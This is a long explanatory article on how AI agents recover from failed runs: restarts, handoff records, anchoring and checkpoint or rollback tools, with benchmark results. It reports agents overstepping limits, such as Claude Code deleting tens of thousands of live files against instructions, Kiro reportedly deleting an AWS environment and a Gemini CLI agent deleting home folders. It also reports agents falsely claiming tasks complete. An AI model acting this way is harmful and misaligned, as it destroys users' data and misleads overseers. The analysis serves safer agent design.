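The study doesn't isolate the value of starting over, because the two designs also differ in their stages, their memory and the amount of history they carry. The gains seem to come at least as much from building on partial work as from replacing it. With Gemini on the proofs, the controller produced about twice as many worker outputs as direct control, but it passed earlier outputs on to later workers about ten times as often.

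The controller can make serious mistakes too. It may discard good partial work that it never rereads, and on chess problems extra checking seems to have led it away from correct answers. It also needs a large call budget. With Opus on ProgramBench and a limit of 400 calls, it scored 56.6%, six points below direct control. An agent with only 60 steps left would probably do better to use them on the task.

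## What should survive a restart?

If the agent at step 40 restarts with nothing saved, it loses four kinds of information, some much easier to replace than others. It loses its edits, including the ones that got half the tests to pass. The new attempt can write them again, but this uses some of the 60 steps left. It also has to relearn which files matter and how they fit together, which may take more steps than redoing the edits. In the failed runs that Shen and colleagues measured, about three-quarters of all steps were reads.

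The record of what failed, and why, exists only in the conversation, so a new attempt without it may well try the same fixes again. Decisions agreed with the user are the hardest to recover, because the agent can't work them out from the code. Suppose the user asked at step 15 that a public function keep its current arguments. If the harness restarts with only the original task, the new attempt may change those arguments and still pass every test.

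### What a failed run contains

A failed run may leave nothing worth keeping. The most direct estimate of how often one leaves something useful comes from *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which found that 54.9% of failed coding runs stayed fairly close to a known good process. The researchers merged successful runs by eight models on each SWE-bench Verified task into a map of paths that had worked, then scored other runs against it. Of 679 failed runs on 47 tasks, about 373 scored at least 40 out of 100, the cutoff for what the paper calls a partial failure.

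Up to 55 points of the score depend on whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order, up to 35 depend on how well its steps match those of successful runs, and 10 go to runs that pass. An agent could therefore work in an orderly way, write nothing useful and still count as a partial failure, so a score of 40 doesn't mean that the files hold 40% of a solution. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that roughly half of failures are recoverable, but they didn't try to recover any. They also left out 13 of their 60 tasks because those had too few successful runs to build a map from, and failed runs on those harder tasks may contain less work worth recovering.

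Benchmarks that score partial progress measure what an agent achieved rather than how it worked. ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, awards points for intermediate steps. Averages in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) imply that an ordinary agent's unsuccessful runs earned about 14% of the available points with Qwen3-14B, 31% with DeepSeek-V3 and 37% with Qwen3.8-27B. With the two stronger models, the agent had therefore completed about a third of the work, on average, in the runs that failed.

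But an agent can earn points for progress and still be in a position it can't win from. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested agents on visual puzzles in which an early move can make a level unsolvable without warning. In one, Bolt Unscrew, the player frees boards by moving their screws into a few empty holes. If every hole fills before a board comes loose, the level is lost. After being told to recover from a lost level, agents restarted 45 times. They created a new dead end in 34 of those attempts, and in 29 of the 34 they had made visible progress first.

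Mistakes in code are easier to recover from than mistakes in a puzzle with no free holes, because an agent can undo an edit. Still, the value of old work depends on how much work it saves in the next attempt, and a progress score doesn't measure that.

### Offering the old edits without the conversation

Wang and colleagues, who built the FailFast monitor, measured this saving by keeping the edits and discarding everything else. When the monitor raises an alarm, their method, RestartSmart, starts the same model on a new attempt with the original code, a fresh budget and none of the old conversation. The old diff isn't applied at the start, but the agent gets a small command-line tool to view, apply or remove it. The researchers warn in the prompt that the old edits may be correct, incomplete or wrong, and they ask the agent to reproduce the issue before trying them.

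After the alarm, the old run continues until it makes another edit and then goes five steps without editing, so that the diff doesn't stop halfway through a change. If the run makes no edit after the alarm, the tool offers the diff as it stood after its last edit. The diff leaves out any new files the agent created.

The researchers ran each of three models 500 times, on 100 SWE-bench Verified issues, and compared this method with a cold restart after the same alarms. The table shows extra tokens, minus those the alarms saved, as a share of the tokens used in ordinary runs.

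| Model, and its success without restarts | Target false-positive rate | Success with old edits on offer | Extra tokens | Success with a cold restart | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 48.2% | 10% | 52.2% | 36.9% | 50.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 48.2% | 25% | 52.0% | 39.2% | 49.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 66.6% | 10% | 69.8% | 30.3% | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 66.6% | 25% | 71.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 18.2% |
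| Gemma4-31B, 62.2% | 10% | 65.2% | 20.5% | 64.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, 62.2% | 25% | 65.2% | 36.9% | 63.6% | 9.8% |

The largest gain, for Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% target, came mostly from losing fewer of the runs that the monitor had wrongly stopped. Cold restarts lost 22 of these 80 runs (27.5%) and rescued 23 of the 114 failing runs, for a net gain of one. When the agent was offered the old edits, it lost only 7 of the 80 (8.8%) and rescued 33 of the 114, for a net gain of 26. The difference of 25 runs came from 15 fewer losses and 10 more rescues.

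Letting the old run finish its edit made a large difference. When the researchers cut it off at the alarm, the agent lost 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs, or about 15 of the 80. Some of these runs may have completed a correct fix during the extra steps, so part of RestartSmart's advantage may come from stopping good runs later. Waiting also uses more tokens, and Wang and colleagues attribute the method's higher cost to this. They didn't compare the two methods at equal cost.

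The advantage over cold restarts is statistically clear for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models pooled, but not for either of the other two alone. The advantage should be smaller for the agent in the running example, which restarts at step 40 of 100 and has only 60 steps left, because every retry in this experiment had a new budget.

The experiment suggests that an agent can use old edits without assuming they are correct. Reusing a failed run this way takes less work than merging its patch with another, which didn't work when Jain and Vedam tried it.

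### Does a written summary repeat the old mistake?

A summary could carry more than a diff does, including the map, the failed fixes and the user's decisions. Wang and colleagues decided against using one because they noticed that long summaries anchored the new attempt to the old attempt's faulty reasoning. But they published no results for summaries, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

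Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on real code in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* They took 181 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to fix bugs in Python projects, and retried each one in five ways, always from the original files. One retry received nothing from the failed attempt, and another received a shortened transcript of it. A third received a lesson that the model had written from that transcript, covering the suspected files, the root cause, what had failed and what to do next. A fourth received test results and a list of edited files, both extracted by a program. The last received both the lesson and the extracted information.

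| Passed on from the failed attempt | Retries that fixed the bug | Retries that edited any source file | Successful retries that failed other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 69.1% | 3 of 54 |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 86.2% | 11 of 71 |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 82.2% | 3 of 67 |
| Extracted results | 35.4% | 79.0% | 9 of 64 |
| Lesson and extracted results | 39.8% | 78.5% | 16 of 72 |

Retries with a record fixed more bugs than those without one in every case, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Strong anchoring should have made them do worse. The transcript's plausible effect ranges from a loss of half a point to a gain of 19 points, so serious harm on average is unlikely. Gains for a larger model, gpt-5.4, were similar in size but even less certain.

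The lesson was no better than the transcript it summarized, and it required an extra call to the model. The lesson usually named the right file, but when the failed attempt had edited any files, those edits pointed to the right file just as often.

The record seems to have helped mainly by getting the agent to act. Without one, 31% of retries ended before the agent had edited any source file, sometimes because it declared the task done at once. With the transcript, the share fell to 14%. Telling the agent only that the previous attempt had failed had no clear effect. Each attempt allowed only eight responses from the model, so agents allowed more responses might give up less often and gain less from a record.

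The study also shows that a small test can easily mislead. After the first 46 tasks, the transcript led by 18.6 points, and the result looked significant, but on the remaining 29 tasks it trailed by 5.9 points. The same caution applies to *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) and similar studies. In that paper, a fresh agent solved 31.6% of tasks on a plain retry, 36.8% with a structured record of one failed round and 47.4% with a record of three. These percentages would fit a set of 38 tasks, in which case the agent solved two more tasks with the record of one round than on a plain retry.

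Some agents gain far more from a record of their failed attempts. In *LEAF* (2026), agents controlling a robot retried 57 tasks they had failed. Within three attempts, they solved 14 with no record, 22 with the old camera images, 29 with the old observations and 36 with the full history. In one failed attempt, the agent reported success while two blue cubes sat on top of a transparent cover. An agent with no record of such an attempt could easily misread the scene the same way.

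The puzzles in *LongPuzzleBench* gave the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues took 24 failed attempts at Bolt Unscrew and restarted each three times from a solvable board, once with the history cleared, once with it kept in full and once with it replaced by a summary the agent had written. None of the 72 retries finished the level, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. In all 24 summaries, the agent blamed poor execution or missing observations, such as a click that hadn't registered. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out, and in 15 summaries it said to resume the failed plan.

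Agents with no memory also kept rebuilding the same dead end, so the apparent anchoring was probably a mistake the model would have made without the summaries. The summaries failed to correct it. Since no retry succeeded, the test couldn't have shown a summary lowering the success rate.

The harm is clearer in an older system. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a lesson after each failure and reads it before the next attempt. The agent, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did household chores in ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one lesson, it kept writing nearly the same one. None of the 121 lessons from those tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but it wrote 14 lessons about a tomato and a microwave.

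When Dixit and colleagues wiped the agent's memory before every attempt, it solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try. Those two had taken it seven and eight attempts when it kept its lessons. The other 14 remained unsolved without memory, so bad lessons were rarely the only obstacle. Replacing the agent's own diagnosis with failures extracted from the log raised the share of lessons that named the right object from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. Newer models are much less likely to forget what the task is.

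The wording of a handoff note may matter too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that leaving a failed action word for word in the context of small models makes them more likely to repeat it. Describing the failed fix in the note, instead of pasting in the command, could avoid this.

On this evidence, anchoring is a risk, but it doesn't justify discarding every record. The records that worked well mostly preserved what had happened, while the harmful ones contained a confident but wrong explanation. An agent writes its explanation just after failing, when it may understand the problem least. A diff can also anchor the next attempt, because it preserves the old idea as code. RestartSmart's instruction to reproduce the issue first may therefore matter as much as leaving out the summary.

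### Choosing which lessons to keep

Yu and colleagues' method for this problem, Rollback-Induced Reflection, returns the environment and the conversation to an earlier point in the run but keeps a separate memory of what the agent has learned. The same model acts as the agent, reviews the run, chooses where to resume and writes the memory.

A review starts when the agent asks for one or when a set number of steps has passed. The agent can't roll back by itself. It can only give a reason for wanting to, and the reviewer decides. If an action has failed because something was missing, such as a tool the agent hasn't picked up yet, the reviewer should let the run continue. It should order a rollback when the agent is going in circles, learning nothing new or following a plan that can't work. After a decision to continue, the reviewer gives an urgency $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which sets the number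 of steps until the next review:

$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min}).$$

With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.75 brings the next review after five steps.

To decide where to resume, the model first picks a stretch of the run that probably contains the mistake. It then compares the saved states in that stretch and chooses the latest one without the cause of the failure, so that it keeps as much good work as possible.

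The memory has four parts: the task, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. Only an action and its result count as evidence, so the agent's plans and guesses can't be recorded as facts. Every cause must be recorded with the conditions under which the action failed, because a note that "X does not work" could stop the agent from trying X in any situation on the next attempt. One failed search isn't enough to record something as impossible. The memory also can't describe the current state, since the rollback has changed it.

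One ALFWorld run shows the intended effect. The task was to put a soap bottle on the toilet, but the agent put a spray bottle there. The rollback returned the spray bottle to its cabinet, and the memory kept a list of what the agent had found in the cabinets. The agent then went to a countertop it hadn't checked, instead of searching those cabinets again, and found the soap bottle there.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and files. Compared with having no recovery method, it raised average success across the three benchmarks from 39.2% to 47.0% with Qwen3-14B, from 62.9% to 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 71.9% to 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B. Reflexion was the best of the other methods with the two Qwen models, at 43.9% and 73.5%, but with DeepSeek-V3 it scored 58.1%, lower than having no recovery method.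 The new method had the highest score in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

The recovery method triggered only about one rollback per task on ScienceWorld, but its reviews and other checks added roughly 10 to 13 model calls per task. The step limits didn't count these calls, so the comparison with an agent that has no recovery method doesn't hold compute equal.

The researchers also removed parts of the method. The table gives success rates on ScienceWorld.

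| Version | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 31.4% | 70.1% |
| Lessons, but no rollback | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| Rollback, but no lessons | 35.4% | 74.2% |
| Lessons, and always back to the start | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Full method | 36.7% | 79.7% |

With the stronger model, keeping the lessons but returning to the start scored worse than keeping them and never going back. It was barely better than no recovery and averaged 49 steps per task, compared with 32 without rollback. Good lessons may therefore not make up for discarding finished work. However, the four-point gap between returning to the start and never going back is only about 11 of the 271 ScienceWorld tasks used here. With the weaker model, the four versions that used lessons, rollback or both scored within three points of each other.

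The strict rules didn't always prevent bad lessons. In another ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it first picked up a hand towel. It could carry only one object, so every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed the failures to the sink and the objects instead of the agent's full hand. The memory eventually listed the correct cloth as something the agent couldn't pick up.

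The first three rollbacks left the towel in the agent's hand, which was the real obstacle. The fourth returned to the beginning and removed that obstacle, but the agent picked up the towel again and headed for the sink. It used all 100 steps without finishing. This is only one run, chosen to illustrate a failure, but it is close to direct evidence of anchoring, because the files and objects were back in a state from which the agent could have succeeded, and what it remembered still led it away from the right object.

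### Handoff files

Developers of coding agents face a similar problem whenever a long job continues in a new session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares it to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's solution was to put the necessary information in files.

In the first session, an initializer agent sets up the project. In every later session, a coding agent makes some progress and leaves structured updates for the next one. Anthropic says the key was letting a new session quickly understand the state of the work from a progress file, claude-progress.txt, and the Git history.

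ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, describes a project to build a copy of the claude.ai website. The initializer listed over 200 features, each with test steps, and marked them all as failing. The list was in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to change or delete entries there than in ordinary text formats. The coding agent works on one feature at a time. When it finishes, it saves the change to Git with a descriptive message, updates the progress file and leaves the code ready to merge. If a change turns out badly, the agent can use Git to return to working code.

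The feature list addresses a problem that Zheng and colleagues measured in long engineering tasks, where agents usually claimed their work was complete when they stopped. An agent that has to check its work against 200 entries marked as failing can't as easily overlook what is missing. Frequent saves also limit how much a restart can destroy, because an agent that abandons its current feature loses only the work on that feature.

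These files record progress better than they record failure, though. If the agent tries a fix and discards it before committing it to Git, the history contains no trace of it. In the next session, the agent will know which features are unfinished but not which approaches have failed, unless it recorded the failures in the progress file.

### A record for the agent at step 40

Suppose the bug in the running example makes a reporting tool export the wrong dates, and six of the 12 tests pass. The agent decides to restart from the original code but keep a record. The record might look like this, with invented details.

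| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | User's decision | The function `export_report` must keep its current arguments (step 15). |
| Current state | Observation | The files match the original code. The file `attempt1.patch` contains the old diff. |
| Map | Observation | `report.py` calls `dates.py` to format each date, and `cache.py` stores the result. |
| Progress | Observation | On the original code, all 12 tests failed. With only the edits to `report.py`, 6 passed (step 22). |
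| First fix | Observation | A new time-zone lookup in `dates.py` left the same 6 tests failing (step 31). |
| Second fix | Observation | Clearing the cache before each export also left them failing (step 39). The first fix was still in place. |
| Pattern | Observation | All 6 remaining tests use dates close to a change of the clocks. |
| Cause | Guess, not tested | `dates.py` may add the time difference twice. To check, print one date before and after formatting. |
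| Old edits | Guess, not tested | The edits to `report.py` are probably worth keeping, and those to `dates.py` probably aren't. |
| Outside effects | Observation | The agent changed nothing outside the project folder. |

The entry for the second fix shows why conditions matter. The agent tried that fix on top of the first, so the two may have interfered with each other. If the entry recorded only that clearing the cache doesn't work, the agent would rule out a fix it has never tested on its own.

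The current state has its own entry because the six passing tests belong to the old code. If the record showed only that half the tests pass, the agent might start the new attempt wrongly assuming that they still do. If the agent cleared its conversation but kept its files, the entry would instead need to note that the edits to `dates.py` are still there. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents do worse when their history omits an error that still exists.

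The harness could fill in most of the observations from its logs, since it already has the test results, the commands and the diff. The model would then need to write only the guesses, each with a quick way to check it. In the example, printing one date takes one step, while a third fix based on the wrong cause could take ten.

The new attempt should reproduce the bug before it opens the old patch, as in RestartSmart. It should also run more than the 12 tests before it finishes. Among the successful retries that Ye and colleagues checked, 15% of those given the old transcript failed other tests in the project, compared with 6% of those given nothing. The numbers are small, but an agent that knows which tests failed last time may write a fix aimed only at those.

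## What can checkpoints and rollback tools bring back?

An agent can redo its lost edits in a new attempt, but the cleanup before a restart can also destroy things it can't recreate, such as a user's data or a project's history. Those can be recovered only if a copy exists somewhere the agent's commands didn't affect.

### Losses during a cleanup

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live project files in 103 seconds while repairing software that analyzes historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the files used as a test environment.

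Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror. The developer counts the rest as live files.

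The script also damaged the project's Git history. Git, the version control system that most programmers use, keeps its history in a folder named `.git`, usually inside the project. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it couldn't restore the files because their stored contents were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another server.

All of this comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls it an allegation. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* cites TechRadar as its source, so the extra coverage adds little evidence.

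*A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a smaller loss from the same month that is easier to check. A subagent, which is a second agent that the main one starts for part of a job, added 25 draft posts to a file that Git was tracking. Meanwhile, the main agent was working in the same folder on a rebase, which reapplies a set of changes on top of a newer version of the project. The rebase had stopped at a conflict, so the main agent ran `git rebase --skip`, a command that Git suggests after a conflict. The command drops the conflicting change, but it also resets the tracked files, and all 25 drafts disappeared.

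Git couldn't restore the 25 drafts because nobody had committed them, so it had never stored their contents. The owners recovered them only because the subagent had left a copy outside the repository. Without that copy, a new attempt could have written 25 different drafts but not recreated the originals. The evidence for the incident is a first-person account, but rulestack also published a five-minute reproduction that needs only Git.

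Amazon disputes the cause of a better-known case. In December 2025, a customer-facing system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was reportedly down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that cites four unnamed people. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

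Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. The company also told reporters it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Amazon thus accepted that an AI tool played some part, but in its published reply it did not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists the deletion as reported and the cause as disputed.

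Both accounts could be largely right. An agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it, and Amazon says the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. Amazon has since required a second person to review changes to live systems. Neither Amazon nor The Decoder mentions any lost data, so the main loss was probably hours of service, which no checkpoint can restore.

### What a checkpoint records

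A checkpoint can restore only what the tool copied before the damage. According to Anthropic's *Checkpointing*, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt that starts a turn, recording the code as it stood before that prompt. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. It saves them with the conversation, so a user can still go back after closing and resuming a session.

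One checkpoint per prompt suits a user who sends many short requests, but an agent that works for hours on a single prompt has only the checkpoint from before its first step. If the agent in the running example received its whole task in one prompt, rewinding the files and the conversation at step 40 would amount to a cold restart. If the user's request at step 15 started a new turn, it would create a second checkpoint, and the agent could keep the work it had done before that request.

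Claude Code also copies only part of the folder. It tracks the files that the agent has changed with its file-editing tools. Rewinding also reverses later changes that shell commands make to a tracked file, but it doesn't restore a file that only shell commands have changed. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* gives `sed -i`, which edits a file in place, as an example of a command whose changes checkpoints can miss. Checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents to files that the main agent hasn't edited, and they normally miss edits by the user and by parallel sessions.

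Under these rules, rewinding would have restored few of the 48,218 files, because the agent's script deleted them and the agent had probably edited only a small share of them in that session. Rewinding probably wouldn't have restored the 25 drafts either, because a subagent wrote them. If the main agent erased the drafts in the same turn they were written, no checkpoint was saved in between.

After a rewind, Claude Code saves the shortened conversation only when the user sends the next prompt. If the user exits first, the removed messages can return in the next session, while the files stay as the rewind left them. The agent would then read about edits that are no longer in the files, a mismatch like the one that lowered agents' scores in the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues.

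Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, saves more. Its agent creates a checkpoint when it finishes a feature or reaches a major milestone, and before it attempts a critical fix. According to Replit, each checkpoint contains all the project's files, the installed packages, the conversation, the agent's memory of the project and the contents of the database. In June 2026, a rollback did not restore the database unless the user chose to include it. Now a rollback restores the development database, which the agent uses for testing, along with the files.

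A rollback never changes the production database, which holds the data of the app's real users. Replit lets the user restore that database separately, to any second of the past seven days by default, or of the past 28 days on some plans. Restoring it doesn't change the code, so a user who wants code and data from the same moment has to restore each in turn and publish the app again.

Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* describes a third design, for Google's command-line agent. Gemini CLI stores a snapshot of the project in a separate Git repository, and also saves the conversation and the tool call the agent was about to make. After a restore, the user can run that call, change it or ignore it. The feature is off by default. The table compares these tools with AgentRewind, the research system in which the agent itself can choose to go back.

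| Tool | When it saves | What a restore returns | What a restore leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each prompt that starts a turn | The conversation, and files the agent has edited with its editing tools | Files that only shell commands changed, and most subagent edits |
| Replit | At milestones the agent reaches | All project files, the development database, the agent's memory | The production database |
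| Gemini CLI | Before a tool call | All project files, the conversation, the pending tool call | Anything outside the project |
| AgentRewind | Before each reply from the model | Files in the workspace, the conversation | Running processes, outside services, some Git history |

### Why shell commands, databases and messages escape

When an agent uses an editing tool, it has to specify which file to change, so the harness can copy that file first. Shell commands don't have to list the files they will change. For example, the command that starts a cleanup script may name only the script, and the harness can't easily determine from it that the script will follow 614 links into another folder.

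The alternative is to compare the whole folder before and after every command. Gemini CLI and AgentRewind take snapshots of the folder, so they can reverse a deletion by a script. But a snapshot protects only the folder it covers. If the agent's workspace had been the mirror, with the live project outside it, a snapshot wouldn't have contained the live files.

Restoring a snapshot of the folder can also undo too much. If a user fixes a typo in one file while the agent works on another, returning the folder to an earlier checkpoint removes the user's fix along with the agent's mistakes. Tracking only the agent's edits avoids much of this problem but misses changes made by scripts the agent runs.

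Databases are harder to roll back because other people keep using them. Suppose an agent damages a shop's order table at 10:00 and somebody notices at 14:00. Restoring the database to 9:59 would undo the damage but also erase four hours of real orders. Replit lets users browse the old data without restoring it, so the shop's owner could look up the damaged rows and repair them by hand, which is slower but keeps the new orders.

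Once an agent has sent an email or completed a payment, it can only offset that action with another, such as sending a correction or issuing a refund. Engineers call this compensation. Someone has to define what would offset each kind of action, and some actions can't be offset well, since a correction, for example, doesn't make the recipient forget the first email.

Researchers have built systems that compensate for an agent's effects on the outside world, but the tools in practical use don't offer this. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 50 agent systems, 12 of them research prototypes or frameworks. Six of those 12 describe this kind of compensation, and three have measured it. Of the 38 harnesses and runtimes in practical use, only two had anything similar, and both only clean up after their own software when a later step fails.

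File checkpoints can't restore cloud environments either. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes an experimental feature that records file changes in a separate Git repository. If Kiro did delete an AWS environment, a feature of this kind could have restored the files in the engineer's folder but not the running service.

### Returning files and conversation together

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the model is about to reply, which gives many more points to return to than one checkpoint per prompt. Each checkpoint pairs the conversation with the state of the files. AgentRewind keeps the file snapshots in a Git repository outside the workspace, separate from any project repository.

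The agent picks one of up to 80 checkpoints and writes a note for the next attempt. The software then stops the run, restores the files, and starts a new process with the conversation up to the checkpoint plus the note. The new process reads the earlier replies and command outputs from a log instead of running the commands again, so it doesn't resend an email that the agent sent before the checkpoint.

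Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learns only which requirement failed first. The order matters because meeting a later requirement too soon can destroy what an earlier one needs. In one task, the agent has to recover coworkers' lost commits and remove leaked passwords from a Git repository. If it purges the passwords first, it permanently deletes the lost commits too.

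The researchers compared AgentRewind with three alternatives. One agent continued from its current state. Another made a warm restart after every failed submission, keeping only a growing record of earlier failures. A third continued like the first, but a separate safety model reviewed each action and could block it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last column is for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

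| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| Start over with a record | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Carry on, with safety review | 34.1 | 36.2 | Not tested |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

AgentRewind did best in every column, but on MettleBench its advantage over starting over was statistically clear for GPT-5.4 and not for the smaller model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents solved only four more tasks with it than by carrying on. On MettleBench, starting over scored 16 points higher than carrying on, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 8 points lower. A likely reason is that many MettleBench tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. An agent can usually fix a bug in its code, but it may have to go back if it has overwritten a file it still needs.

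In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images, then catalog images that included six deliberately broken test files, which had to stay broken. In the run where it continued from its partial work, the agent repaired the library but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It later made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements.

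The agent that started over got the original files back every time but lost its repairs to the library. After 26 restarts, it had met eight requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but returned to the point just before it ran the catalog program, so it kept the repaired library. It had a note describing what the wrong setting had done, and it finished the task.

The researchers also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

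| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files return, but the conversation doesn't | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation return, but without a note | 51.2% |
| Conversation returns, but the files don't | 43.9% |

An agent that never went back solved 62.2%, and two of the reduced versions did worse. Restoring the conversation alone, an option Claude Code also offers its users, did worst, probably because the agent finds edits it has no record of making. Going back without a note removes the damage but lets the agent repeat the mistake that caused it, which is another reason to carry lessons across a rollback.

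The most direct test used 50 runs that had carried on until they failed repeatedly at the same requirement. Each run was copied twice, and the agents in both copies were told to try a different approach, but only one could rewind. The agent that could rewind completed the task in 15 of the 50 cases and failed in the other 35, while the agent that could only carry on completed it in 4. Both started with the same files and conversation, so a luckier start doesn't explain the difference.

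These results probably overstate what a coding agent would gain in ordinary work. In the benchmark, the agent got feedback after every submission on whether it had failed and where, which agents rarely get. The runs also had no limit on steps, time or tokens, so an agent could rewind as often as it liked. The agent in the running example has 60 steps left and can only use its own tests to find out what is wrong.

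AgentRewind also doesn't restore everything inside the workspace. When it restores a checkpoint, it deletes caches and build folders and leaves files with passwords and other secrets as they are. If the workspace is itself a Git repository, it restores the working files but not the `.git` folder. Restoring a checkpoint after a rebase could therefore leave an agent with its old files and a Git history that still contains the rebase. A system like this would probably have saved the 25 lost drafts, though, because it copies tracked files whichever agent wrote them and would have taken a snapshot before the main agent's next command.

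### What users report

Benchmarks measure recovery under controlled conditions, but Hapuarachchi used public evidence up to November 2026 to study what happens when people rely on it. Hapuarachchi sorted the recovery features of 50 systems into eight kinds, including checkpoints, rollback, human approval and logs. For each kind in each system, Hapuarachchi recorded the strongest public evidence that the feature works. Features got the highest grade if an identifiable person had reported using them in a real run.

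Of the 128 such reports, all about the 38 harnesses and runtimes, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure, while 10 are unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint recovered the run fully in 1 of 27 reports and failed in 13. Typically, users could resume a session only after deleting leftover lock files by hand, or the session came back without its settings. Rollback recovered the run fully in 1 of 15 reports.

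Rollback tools can undo too much or too little, as two of the rollback cases show. A user of Aider, a coding agent, reversed a bad edit with the undo command and lost their own uncommitted work. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

Hapuarachchi stresses that these counts don't measure how often recovery fails. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is issues on GitHub, where many projects track bugs. People open an issue when something breaks, so successful recoveries are almost never reported there.

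If users report failures more often than successes, public reports can make rollback look much less reliable than it is. Suppose users roll back 1,000 times and it works 950 times. If they report one in ten failures and one in a thousand successes, there would be five public reports of failure and about one of success. Only about one in six reports would describe a success, although rollback worked 95% of the time.

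Each system contributes at most one result for each kind of feature, so the 128 reports also aren't a random sample of incidents, and a tool with a million users counts as much as one with a thousand. AI agents coded the evidence in two separate passes, one by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6 Astra. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label, but no second person checked them independently.

Comparing features with each other is somewhat safer than relying on the totals, because the same bias affects every feature, though perhaps not equally. Logs did best, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because a saved transcript often let the user work out what had happened and repair it. But people usually mention a log because it helped them solve a problem, whereas checkpoints usually come up when they fail to load. A log also can't replace a missing copy. In the September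 case, the script's log contained a count of every deletion but didn't help recover any of the files.

Of 22 reports on human approval, 7 described full recoveries and 9 described failures. In one failure, a Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" for a package installation that had become stuck, and the agent then ran a delete command on the user's home folders. Approval prevents a loss only if the user understands what they are approving, and a blanket permission also covers commands the user has not yet seen.

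### How often to save, and how long to keep

Engineers who run long computations on large machines have an old rule for spacing checkpoints. John Young derived it in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006. Let $C$ be the time it takes to save, $M$ the average time between failures and $T$ the working time between saves. Saving takes up about $C/T$ of the working time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, and failures come once every $M$, so they waste about $T/(2M)$. The total is

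$$W(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{2CM}.$$

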